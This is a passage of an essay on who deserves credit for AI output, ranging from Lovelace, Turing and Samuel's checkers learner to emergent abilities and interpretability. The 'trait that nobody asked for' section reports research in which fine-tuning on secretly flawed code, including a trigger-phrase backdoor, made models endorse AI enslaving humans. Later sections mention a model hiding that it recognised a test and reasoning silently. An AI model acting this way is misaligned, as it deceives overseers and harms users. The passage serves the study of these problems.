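In January 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that the hottest new programming language was English. Haldar took this almost literally in *LLMs are compilers* and argued that a language model translates English into a programming language, much as a compiler translates a programming language into machine code. The idea is still popular. *Read The Code (Sometimes)* (Fabisevich, 2026) quotes the developer Steven Troughton-Smith, who says that AI agents "are the new compilers" and expects people to stop reviewing the code that models write, just as they don't usually check what a compiler produces. If the comparison holds, the prompt is the program and the user is the programmer, so the user gets the credit.

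Lerner (2026), in *AI is programming’s next abstraction. What should we teach?*, defends a similar view after more than 30 years of teaching programming. Lerner reports getting more done with fewer bugs in about a year of coding with AI, without defining any data structures or database schemas (plans for how a database stores its records). This supports coding with AI, but it is also a reason not to give Lerner all the credit, because the programs presumably contain data structures that Lerner didn't design. Programmers who moved from machine code to C also stopped deciding where their code sits in memory, but the rules of C ensure that this rarely affects what a program does, whereas the design of a database schema often does.

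In *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?*, Seemann (2026) thinks the answer depends on what "abstraction" means. He quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1972 that the purpose of abstracting is to create a level at which one can be "absolutely precise". Everyday English doesn't meet that standard, though people can write precisely in it with effort.

The comparison with compilers works best when the request is itself a program. In *The end of programming*, Dix (2026) describes how one developer used AI agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days, produced more than a million lines of code and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. The old code already determined what Bun should do, so most of the credit for what Bun does stays with the people who designed it.

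Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) argues that even translation is less safe than it looks. The security firm asked three leading models to translate a short C function, which adds one to a whole number, into Python. All three gave the same answer, which differs from the original for very large numbers. Python returns a larger number, while the C standard doesn't define what happens. This would be a mistake under CompCert's stricter version of C, which defines the result, but it is not clearly one by Leroy's condition, which doesn't apply when the source program can go wrong.

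The firm complains more broadly that a model may answer the same request differently each time. That is a good reason to test the code, but it matters less for deciding who deserves credit. If a model always turned "sort the customer list" into the same program, the user would still not have chosen the program's details.

Eline thinks the real difference is what happens when something goes wrong. People can trace a compiler's bug to particular lines of its code and repair them, but nobody can reliably find the weights behind a model's mistake. This also affects credit. If a compiled program does something clever, one can usually point to where the programmer wrote it. If the program came from a one-line prompt, there may be no such place in the prompt, and nobody can point to one in the weights either.

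Keles, whose essay prompted Eline's, argues that even if a model never made a mistake, someone who asked it for a note-taking app would become more like a consumer picking among products than a producer. The app could resemble Notion, Apple Notes or nothing that exists, and the user might not notice until later which decisions had gone into it. This argument seems right for short requests but too harsh for long, exact ones. Keles also expects the ability to specify what one wants to become the core skill in programming.

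Clever people can lack the skill of telling an AI system what they want. In *Prompting Is Programming*, Brethorst (2026) describes watching a friend, a liberal arts professor, try repeatedly and fail to get the right result from Claude. Each reply was reasonable given what the professor had typed but slightly off, because they never stated their goal. Someone who could have stated it would deserve some credit for the better result.

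### A calculator for words

In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, Willison (2023) used this phrase to discourage people from treating ChatGPT as a search engine. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used it too, and has compared reactions to ChatGPT with the old fear that calculators would ruin mathematics teaching. Later that year, Simon Willison’s Weblog (2023) quoted Anthony Bucci’s objection that a calculator, unlike a chatbot, has well-defined uses and responds to its keys in well-understood ways.

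Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, gives five reasons for dropping the phrase. Most, such as the low pay of the workers who label data and the models' bias towards mainstream English, have little to do with credit. One relevant reason is that a chatbot's output, unlike a calculator's, isn't limited to the one correct answer.

Eldin Milak of Curtin University defended the phrase in ScienceAlert in September 2025, arguing that language models do calculate, because they work out which words tend to go together. For example, English speakers say "strong tea" and not "powerful tea", and a model can learn such patterns from the statistics of text. This is compatible with Rodriguez Louro's point, since a machine can calculate at every step even when the request has no correct answer. No poem is the correct output for "write a poem about autumn", so the person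 who typed those words can't claim to have already decided what the poem would be.

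## Can a machine produce anything its makers did not put in?

If the person who asks for a poem doesn't decide how it turns out, perhaps the people who built the system do. A century before there were electronic computers, people were already arguing that a machine can only give back what its makers put into it, so whatever is good in its output is really theirs.

### What Lovelace denied

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Punched cards would specify the engine's operations. In her last note, Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of its powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, its job was to make available what people already knew.

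Lovelace expected the engine to produce numbers that nobody knew, although this remark can suggest otherwise out of context. In the previous note, she points out that nobody has to calculate a formula's result before giving the formula to the engine, as long as somebody knows which operations to go through. One of her examples is the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the irregularities in its orbit, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. Lovelace thought the engine would eliminate the errors in calculation. She also imagined people inventing formulas arbitrarily and getting results they would never otherwise have thought of, though she considered this little more than an amusement.

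Lovelace accepted that the engine's answers could be new but denied that it could supply the method. She also thought that putting mathematics into a form the engine could use would throw new light on the subject, but people would make those discoveries.

### Turing's two replies

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discusses "Lady Lovelace's objection" that a machine can't originate anything. He agrees that Lovelace had no evidence that one could, but denies that this shows it couldn't. Babbage's Analytical Engine, the machine she was writing about, was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then in principle the Analytical Engine could have too.

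Turing then considers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replies that machines surprise him frequently. He admits that this is largely because he guesses too hastily what they will do and gets it wrong. He expects a critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind and "reflect[s] no credit on the machine". He answers that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

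He blames the objection on the false assumption that as soon as we know a fact, we know everything that follows from it. People who assume this will see no merit in working out consequences, even though mathematicians do little else when they prove a theorem.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, complains that Turing replaced a claim about originating things with one about surprising people. Rainbows can surprise us, but they are nobody's original work. Delacroix thinks originating something takes "creative autonomy", the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make something new of them. A pupil who has mastered long division has only "operational" autonomy, and Delacroix says the same of the Go program AlphaGo, even when it made a move that astonished experts. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) also warns against confusing surprising results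 with creativity.

The criticism of Turing's first reply seems right, but Delacroix's standard is more demanding than anything in Lovelace's note, which is only about whether we know how to order the machine to do what it does.

Turing's other reply meets that standard. He suggests building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments, instead of writing a program that thinks like an adult. A reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done. The teacher will often know little about what is happening inside the machine, but can still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Given this, Turing finds it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

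Turing argues that a machine that follows fixed rules can still change some of its rules, though this may seem paradoxical. The rules for learning stay the same, he says, while the rules that change are more limited and only temporarily valid. He compares this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it. He had taught one child machine a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

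### How Samuel's program learned checkers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, soon provided a much better example. In his spare time, he wrote programs that played checkers (draughts). In 1955 he finished the first one that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television the next year. His 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes how it worked.

Nobody could make a computer examine every possible game, because there are about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves to consider. So the program looks a few moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a score. It assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for it, and it picks the move with the best score on that assumption. The score is a weighted sum of features of the board:

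score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a number that compares the two sides on one feature, such as how many squares their pieces can move to, and each *w* is the weight of that feature.

To adjust the weights, the program needs a way to detect wrong scores. Samuel had it compare the score it gave a position with the score it got a move later by looking ahead. Looking ahead is more reliable, so if the two scores differ, the program treats the first as probably wrong.

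Suppose that there are only three features. Being one piece ahead has a fixed weight of 8, mobility has a weight of 1, and control of the centre has a weight of 3. In the current position the sides have equal pieces, the program is 4 ahead on mobility and 1 behind in the centre. The score is

8 × 0 + 1 × 4 + 3 × (−1) = 1

After both sides have moved, the program looks ahead and finds that it will probably win a piece. In the position it expects to reach, it is 1 piece ahead, 2 ahead on mobility and still 1 behind in the centre:

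8 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 7

The difference, which Samuel called delta, is 7 − 1 = 6, so the earlier position's score was too low. Mobility had raised that score, so its weight should increase, and the centre had lowered it, so its weight should decrease. If we change each weight by 1, both become 2, and the earlier position scores 6, much closer to 7.

The new weights can change how the program plays. Suppose it later has to choose between two moves that leave the pieces equal:

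| Move | Mobility | Centre | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Before the adjustment it would have chosen A, and now it chooses B.

The real program kept a running record of how well each feature's contribution had agreed with the sign of delta. It set the weights from that record, so a single surprise made less difference. It used 16 of 38 features at a time. When one seemed useless for long enough, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

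Much of the training consisted of games between two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too many games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with weights that no small change could improve.

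### What Samuel put in and what he did not

Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the list of features, and the procedures for looking ahead and learning. He also supplied the goal, which was to have more pieces than the opponent, and fixed it so that learning could not change it. If he had reversed the goal, the program would have got better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

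Fixing this feature also prevented the program from reaching perfect but meaningless agreement between its scores by basing them only on things that never change, such as the number of squares on the board.

Samuel didn't supply the program's final weights, because he didn't know what they should be. He also chose not to improve its play by giving it standard openings. After 13 or 14 games in the second series of tests, many of the features turned out to have started with the wrong sign, so the program had been counting advantages as disadvantages or the reverse. The learning procedure corrected them. After 42 games and 1,039 rounds of adjustments, the program gave a weight of 65,536 to having kings in the centre and −256 to having ordinary pieces far forward.

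The program could not invent its own features. Samuel wanted it to, but knew no satisfactory way to make it do so. Some features on his list were loosely related to ideas that experts use, and he had found others more or less by accident. He couldn't work out how to program some of the experts' other ideas, so the program could never use them.

### The exchange in *Science*

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, attacks the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener was worried less about credit than about safety. People who held this belief often inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He replied that a machine might act too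 fast for anyone to understand it in time to intervene, even if they could understand it eventually.

He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The checkers programs were his main evidence. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, they could clearly outplay their programmer. They could only consider a fixed list of factors, but he thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted the factors. He admitted that they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

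Samuel's paper gives a shorter time, 8 or 10 hours. But Wiener's figure isn't absurd. The first 28 training games averaged 68 moves each, and Samuel usually limited the program to about 30 seconds a move, which comes to at most about 16 hours.

Beating Samuel was also a modest achievement. Decent amateurs who played the program during the first tests called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of those tests it had become "a better-than-average player". Samuel reports in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that even a much improved version couldn't outplay the masters.

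Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, in which he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argues, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought anyone who denied this had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines do.

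Wiener answered the point about programmers a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.* He grants that in one sense the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argues that the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he would have beaten his program easily, but it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable period. Samuel, who was no expert, started winning again after more instruction and practice.

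Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears about automation "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings.

Wiener's argument from Samuel's defeats doesn't quite work. Someone who writes a perfect program for noughts and crosses can foresee every move it will make and still never beat it. And a checkers program that learned nothing might beat its author by looking further ahead and making no mistakes. The corrected signs are better evidence for Wiener, because they show the program finished with better weights than Samuel had given it.

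Samuel is more convincing about intentions. The program aimed to win only because he had made it do so, and he could have made it aim to lose by changing one sign. But Wiener could accept this. An employee who finds a cheaper way to ship the company's goods is pursuing the employer's aim, but the employer may not have known that the cheaper way existed.

Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of free will also leaves out a possibility. Many philosophers believe that our actions have causes like everything else in nature and that we act freely anyway. If they are right, one can reject magic, accept that the program and its author both work by natural causes, and still believe in free will.

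### Two meanings of "put in"

When people say that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in, they may mean that the program logically implies its output. In this sense the claim is nearly true. Samuel's program would arrive at the same weights if it ran again from the same starting point against the same moves.

But the same is true of mathematics. The axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem proved from them, yet we credit a theorem to the person who proved it, not to whoever wrote down the axioms. People may be in a similar position. Turing asks who can be certain that their original work was not just the growth of a seed that a teacher planted.

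Chance makes the logical reading look even less relevant. Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines, since searching at random can work well. If Samuel's program had made some choices at random, its weights would no longer have followed from the program and the opponents' moves. It would be odd if that took credit away from Samuel.

The claim could also mean that the programmer already knew whatever comes out. This is false of Samuel's program and of much simpler ones. Lovelace's engine would have calculated coefficients that nobody knew. Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester that took in one sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Even if Turing himself didn't know what reply he would get, that wouldn't show that the machine had originated it, because he had written the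 procedure that produced it.

Lovelace's phrase "know how to order" suggests a more useful question, which is whether the programmer knew how to do what the machine did. People who program a machine to multiply know how to multiply. Samuel knew how to make a machine get better at checkers, but he didn't know how to weigh mobility against control of the centre, and the program found weights that worked. Even if he knew how to order the program to find them, he didn't know how to choose them himself, just as a parent can know how to find a good piano teacher without knowing how to play the piano.

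By this standard, Samuel's program did produce something he hadn't put in, though only a set of weights for features he had mostly picked himself. His reply to Wiener fits this kind of program better than it fits most others. In the 1959 paper, Samuel describes his approach as a highly organised program designed to learn only certain specific things. He contrasts it with the "neural-net approach", which starts with random connections and which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He chose his own because it was far more efficient on the computers of the time. Today's language models come from the neural-net approach, and during training they develop features that nobody listed for them and some abilities that nobody planned.

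### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test that a machine could pass. They thought that the Turing test encourages programmers to trick the judges. To pass their test, as Research & Development World explains it, a machine has to produce something creative in a way that its designer cannot explain. Samuel's program would fail because it regularly printed out its leading weights, which Samuel could use to explain its moves.

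The difficulty is that the result depends on the designer's understanding as much as on the machine. An unchanged program could pass on Monday and fail on Friday because its designer had spent the week studying it. We don't judge people this way. A poet still gets credit for a poem after a biographer works out how they came to write it.

It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. The engineers who trained a language model can explain any output as the result of the training procedure, the weights and the prompt. If that is enough, no language model will pass the test. If they have to explain why the model wrote this poem rather than another, they usually can't, and any model that writes a decent poem will pass.

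The computer scientist Mark Riedl objected that the test has no clear or measurable parameters, and he proposed a replacement, Lovelace 2.0. In his version, an evaluator sets constraints that the machine's story or picture has to meet, and nobody has to judge whether the result is surprising. This is easier to apply, but what the designer knew no longer matters, so a machine could pass by following a method its designer had written out in full.

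## Do AI systems have abilities that nobody designed?

When people say that a language model has "emergent" abilities, they may be making any of three claims:

- **Nobody wrote the ability in.** No engineer gave the model a procedure for the task.
- **Nobody predicted it.** Before training, nobody could have said that the model would be able to do the task.
- **Nobody can explain it from the parts.** Even someone who can look up every weight can't tell why the model can do the task.

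An ability can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Samuel hadn't written the weights in his checkers program, but he could use them to explain its moves. Turing defied anyone to predict the replies of a program even though he had written every step of it.

### Explaining a whole from its parts

The claim about explanation has a strong version and a weak one. In strong emergence, a whole has powers that no arrangement of its parts could account for. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), finds this idea "uncomfortably like magic" and defines a weaker kind. A property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's conditions and the rules for how its parts change, but only by simulating those changes step by step.

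Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Each square of a grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. People found that number by running the rules, and the rules account for every step.

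A language model's output likewise follows from its weights, its code, the prompt and any random numbers the software draws. Samuel could accept weak emergence without believing in magic. But failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that an ability is weakly emergent, because Bedau requires that no shortcut exist. If researchers discover a short explanation of how a model adds numbers, its ability to add was never weakly emergent.

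### Abilities that appear as models grow

AI researchers usually call an ability "emergent" when nobody could predict it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) use the term for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones don't. They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. More than 5,500 later works have cited the 2022 paper, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the subject across the sciences.

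Many reported examples of such abilities involve few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem. The small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but the version with 13 billion weights did much better. On a set of exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

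The researchers who built GPT-3 did not foresee one of these abilities. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its full size of 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different design. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same type with 540 billion weights, and it beat chance without those changes.

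The size at which a model gains an ability also depends on how people train it and what they ask it to do. GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples. But when other researchers trained models to write out the intermediate steps, writing them out began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million weights.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a piece of text, such as a word or a digit) and that it counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

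probability of a correct answer = *p*¹⁰

| Accuracy per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the score rises by about 0.11, but a change half as large, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises it by 0.49. On a graph, the model seems to learn the task suddenly, even though it was improving all along.

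Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, and the improvement became much smoother. They found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under only two scoring rules. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks just by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that this didn't let anyone predict the model size at which scores would rise.

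Schaeffer and his colleagues have a good answer to the claim that nobody could have predicted these abilities. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains, they argue that if an ability is called emergent because it is unpredictable, a better score can remove that reason, but they don't tell anyone to stop using all-or-nothing scores.

An ability can improve smoothly even if nobody designed it. A model's accuracy at addition, for example, can rise gradually from 0.5 to 0.99 without any engineer having given it a procedure for adding.

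Wei and colleagues note that pre-training doesn't explicitly include the few-shot tasks, but web text can contain examples of a task that nobody put there as a lesson. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in PaLM's training data, covering at least 44 languages. Models they trained without the bilingual text translated worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. Many people had therefore unknowingly supplied PaLM with examples of translation, even though nobody wrote a translation procedure into it.

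### Jumps that remain

Changing the score doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) took models partway through training and tested them on two sets of multiple-choice exams. One of the scores it used was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, while one that gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Gradual progress improves this score, but performance still stayed flat until the models' average error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then it improved.

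*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical example of a real jump in ability. In its retrieval problem, a model can't solve a task of a given difficulty at all unless it has a minimum number of layers, and no change of scoring rule removes that limit. But anyone who knows the limit can predict which models will fail, so even a real jump can be predictable. For most everyday tasks, nobody knows how many layers a model needs.

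More recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sudden rise in a test score is poor evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but reports that other measurements show discontinuities in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly under a finer one.

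That seems to be mostly a question about the word. The pass-or-fail score is often the one people care about, since a proof with one false step is invalid. Anyone forecasting what models will do should look at the finer score too.

### Predicting the loss and predicting the skills

Developers can predict one thing about a model fairly well, which is its loss, or average error at predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability *p* that it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do this for all *N* tokens in a text, and average:

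loss = −(1/*N*)(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, while 0.9 adds only 0.11. For a given training method, the loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power increases. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' loss on code from its own systems that it had kept out of their training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The typical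 probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

The loss is predictable for a fixed method but not necessarily from one year to the next, because people improve the methods. A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble with pre-training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's separate concern that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

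It is harder to predict which skills a model with a given loss will have. OpenAI did correctly predict, before finishing GPT-4, how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. So the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was exaggerating when he wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. But GPT-4's technical report also describes a test on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 did very well.

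The loss also leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same loss after pre-training, scores on such an index rose about half as fast over time as they did among the best models overall.

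Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to make the model better at reasoning. In 2022, researchers found that large models could reason in steps if prompted the right way. Developers now train models to do this. They intended today's models to be good at mathematics, although nobody wrote down the methods the models use.

### A trait that nobody asked for

Training can also give a model traits that its trainers didn't want or expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

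The model gave misaligned answers to eight questions about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended dangerous things to a bored user and wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers chose questions that showed the effect well, so the 20% figure isn't a rate for ordinary use.

The researchers also trained other versions to find out what caused the misalignment. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flaws alone weren't enough, and the assistant secretly harming the user seems to have been what mattered. Another model learned to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, and it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was there.

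*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the results came out found them highly unexpected. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models with as few as 500 million weights on bad medical advice.

Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI soon explained part of it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the damage. In hindsight the result makes some sense, because someone who secretly sabotages other people's code probably behaves badly in other ways too.

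Nobody wrote this trait in, and experts didn't predict it, but it now has an explanation. Traits that developers welcome can appear in the same way. In 2022, OpenAI trained an early model to follow instructions. Almost all of the training examples were in English, but the model also followed instructions in other languages.

### Are AI systems grown or built?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are grown more than built. He compares training to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. People set the conditions, but they can't predict the exact structure that results and find it hard to explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue, in the "Grown, Not Crafted" chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that engineers understand the process that adjusts the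 weights but not the system it produces. Pachocki writes that most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from pre-training, a simpler and "less interpretable process".

The comparison with plants is misleading in some ways. A tomato seed already contains the genes of a tomato, so no gardener can grow a rose from it. But the same kind of network, starting from random weights, can learn to write English or to forecast the weather, depending on the data and objective people choose. Raschka mentions one such choice, how much code to include in the training data.

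Training an AI system is similar to breeding animals. Someone who breeds the fastest greyhounds in each generation gets faster greyhounds on purpose, without designing their muscles. Developers similarly decide what behavior to reward, and the training procedure finds weights that produce it. Whether this is enough for developers to deserve credit for a system's abilities depends on how much of a result someone has to intend to deserve credit for it.

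Amodei also says that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes. That is debatable, since Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 and nobody explained how it relieves pain until the 1970s. But aspirin does only a few things, and doctors could test for most of them. A language model can do so many things that its developers keep discovering new ones after releasing it.

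### What researchers can explain

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes what its researchers found inside a Claude model from 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. Nobody had programmed this method. When asked how it had done the sum, the model incorrectly described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the one.

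The researchers also studied how the model writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the model already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the second line before starting to write it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Pre-training scores a model only on predicting the next token, so it is a little surprising that it learned to plan a whole line.

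Those explanations cover small pieces of behaviour, and researchers disagree about how much further they can go. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems.

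Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. Researchers used to think that most of a network's neurons, or processing units, did several unrelated jobs at once. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of the cases he looked at in a newer model have one main job, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and his figures preliminary. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how billions of weights combine to produce a proof.

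Researchers can also easily find false explanations. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got results that seemed to show the fish responding to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The paper calls for researchers to test each explanation against alternatives.

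A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The training rewarded both copies for more accurate reconstructions. It did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked the descriptions with other methods. When they used the technique on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

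In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team, of which he is a member, now puts work that could make AI systems safer within about 18 months ahead of fully understanding neural networks. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a model's activity into text is going better, but the team doesn't consider the tools for this reliable enough to be the main defence. Reading what models write is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

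## Do builders deserve credit for results they did not intend or foresee?

Suppose a mathematician thinks of a lemma (a small theorem that helps to prove a bigger one) and asks a language model to prove it. The model produces a proof that uses an idea nobody has tried. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the lemma, and most of them couldn't follow the proof. It isn't obvious that they deserve any credit for the proof.

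### The case against the builders

People usually connect credit with three conditions:

- **Intention.** The person was trying to bring the result about.
- **Foresight.** The person expected the result.
- **Control.** The person could steer what happened towards this result and away from others.

It would be too strict to require all three. A chemist who is looking for a glue and notices that she has made a good lubricant deserves some credit for it, though she neither intended nor expected it. So the strongest version of the argument requires only one:

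1. Someone deserves credit for a result only if they intended it, foresaw it or controlled it.
2. The builders of a language model did none of these things for a particular proof.
3. Therefore they don't deserve credit for that proof.

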